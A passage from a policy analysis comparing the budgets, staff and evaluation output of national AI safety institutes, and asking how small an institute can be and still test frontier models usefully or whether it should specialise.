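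Bodies that already test models do seem to run more tests when they get more money. With the extra $16 million, NIST planned to publish eight evaluations of frontier models in 2027 instead of four, and 12 instead of five by 2029. Only about a third of the increase was for pay and benefits, and much of the rest was for research contracts, outside services, equipment and communications. Staff counts therefore leave out most of the cost of the additional tests.

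These are an agency's own projections, written to persuade Congress, and they count only published reports. According to Transformer, the US government stopped the centre from publishing its assessments in June 2026, although testing continued. The centre's public output fell to nothing for reasons that had little to do with its budget, and a count of its publications would not have reflected the work its staff were still doing.

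The British institute has more visible results than the American centre. DSIT reported in July 2026 that the institute had tested more than 30 advanced models. Transformer notes that OpenAI's published documentation for GPT-5.6, and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable, credit the British institute with finding several vulnerabilities and the American centre with none. The difference is what one would expect from a budget eight or nine times as large, but it may also reflect what each body was allowed to publish.

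Transformer's own explanation is partly political. The British institute has close links to the centre of government. Its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI, and it works with the national cybersecurity agency. The American centre has some of the strongest technical staff in Washington, yet its tests had little apparent influence on the government's decision to restrict Anthropic's models, and more money alone would not have changed that.

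The amount of research a body can fund depends more closely on its budget. Twice the money would let CIFAR pay for roughly twice as many Canadian projects. Guidance depends much less on money or staff. A few people who know the subject can write a guide to red teaming, and 60 authors would not make it twice as good as 30 would. Its effect depends on whether companies use it.

France and Singapore are harder to compare because figures for them are missing, although Singapore's leading role in the joint tests suggests that it has enough specialists for that work.

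### How small is too small?

The people who argue for a minimum size are mostly thinking of frontier models. In MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026), the British institute argues that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", and that cheaper ones risk underestimating what a model can do. Suppose an AI agent breaks into a simulated network once in every 50 attempts. A tester with money for only ten attempts will probably see them all fail and report that the model is harmless, while one with money for 500 will see about ten successes. On this view, a small institute's tests can do harm by reassuring people who should be worried.

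Jay Obernolte, the Republican congressman behind a bill to give the American centre a basis in law, thinks the centre will need about $100 million (€87 million) a year. His bill provides $20 million. FedScoop reports that he proposed raising this to $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody could yet know the right amount. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, also supported more resources and stressed that people who can test models could easily earn more in the private sector. Japanese Prime Minister Takaichi based her goal of 200 staff on a similar comparison with Britain.

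None of them has shown what the minimum is. The British institute also has an interest in the argument, because it is the body that can afford expensive tests. The American centre has tested frontier models on about €9 million a year, which counts against any very high minimum. It has advantages that a small country can't easily copy, including agreements with developers based in the United States. Still, a few dozen specialists with access to models can evidently do some of this work on their own.

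Evaluating models regularly and in several fields is harder. NIST's proposed expansion, which would double the number of published evaluations, would cost about €14 million a year, three times the Korean institute's running costs budget in 2025. Its 34 posts include research scientists, engineers and evaluation specialists, but only two experts in offensive cyber operations. An institute with six evaluators would struggle to cover hacking, biology and autonomous agents at once, however skilled they are.

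CSIS argued in 2024 that the Network's members should specialise according to their comparative advantage, with mature institutes taking on larger responsibilities and others contributing in narrower ways. It warned that if every member led its own project, the Network could lose focus and put pressure on institutes that were not ready. The Japan AI Safety Institute similarly defends its own size, describing itself as a small group of experts who do advanced work in a widening field, though it also plans to build its own capacity for testing.

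There is good evidence that small bodies can contribute things that large ones lack. In the joint tests, a British team of 200 would not have noticed the automated judge's errors on Japanese answers without people who read Japanese. Standards work also needs few people, since one well-prepared committee member can influence a text that thousands of companies later use. Small institutes can involve other organisations, as Japan's did in January 2026 when it invited private security companies to join Singapore's red-teaming challenge.

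CSIS still thought capacity mattered when countries specialised. It suggested that countries wishing to join the Network should first show a minimum level of expertise, and that members who contributed more should have more say. A country that specialises may therefore save money but lose influence over which risks the Network examines.

It also has to rely on its partners to keep sharing. CSIS wanted the United States to lead the Network and commit enough resources to justify that role. Less than two years later, the American centre was no longer publishing its assessments. An institute that relied on those reports would have had to find another source at short notice or ask for the results privately.

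A body with 20 or 30 staff is probably still better off specialising, because a scaled-down version of the British programme would produce the falsely reassuring tests that the British institute warns about. A team of six evaluators, like the Korean institute's, could plausibly check partners' results, provided it doesn't also have to test every new model.
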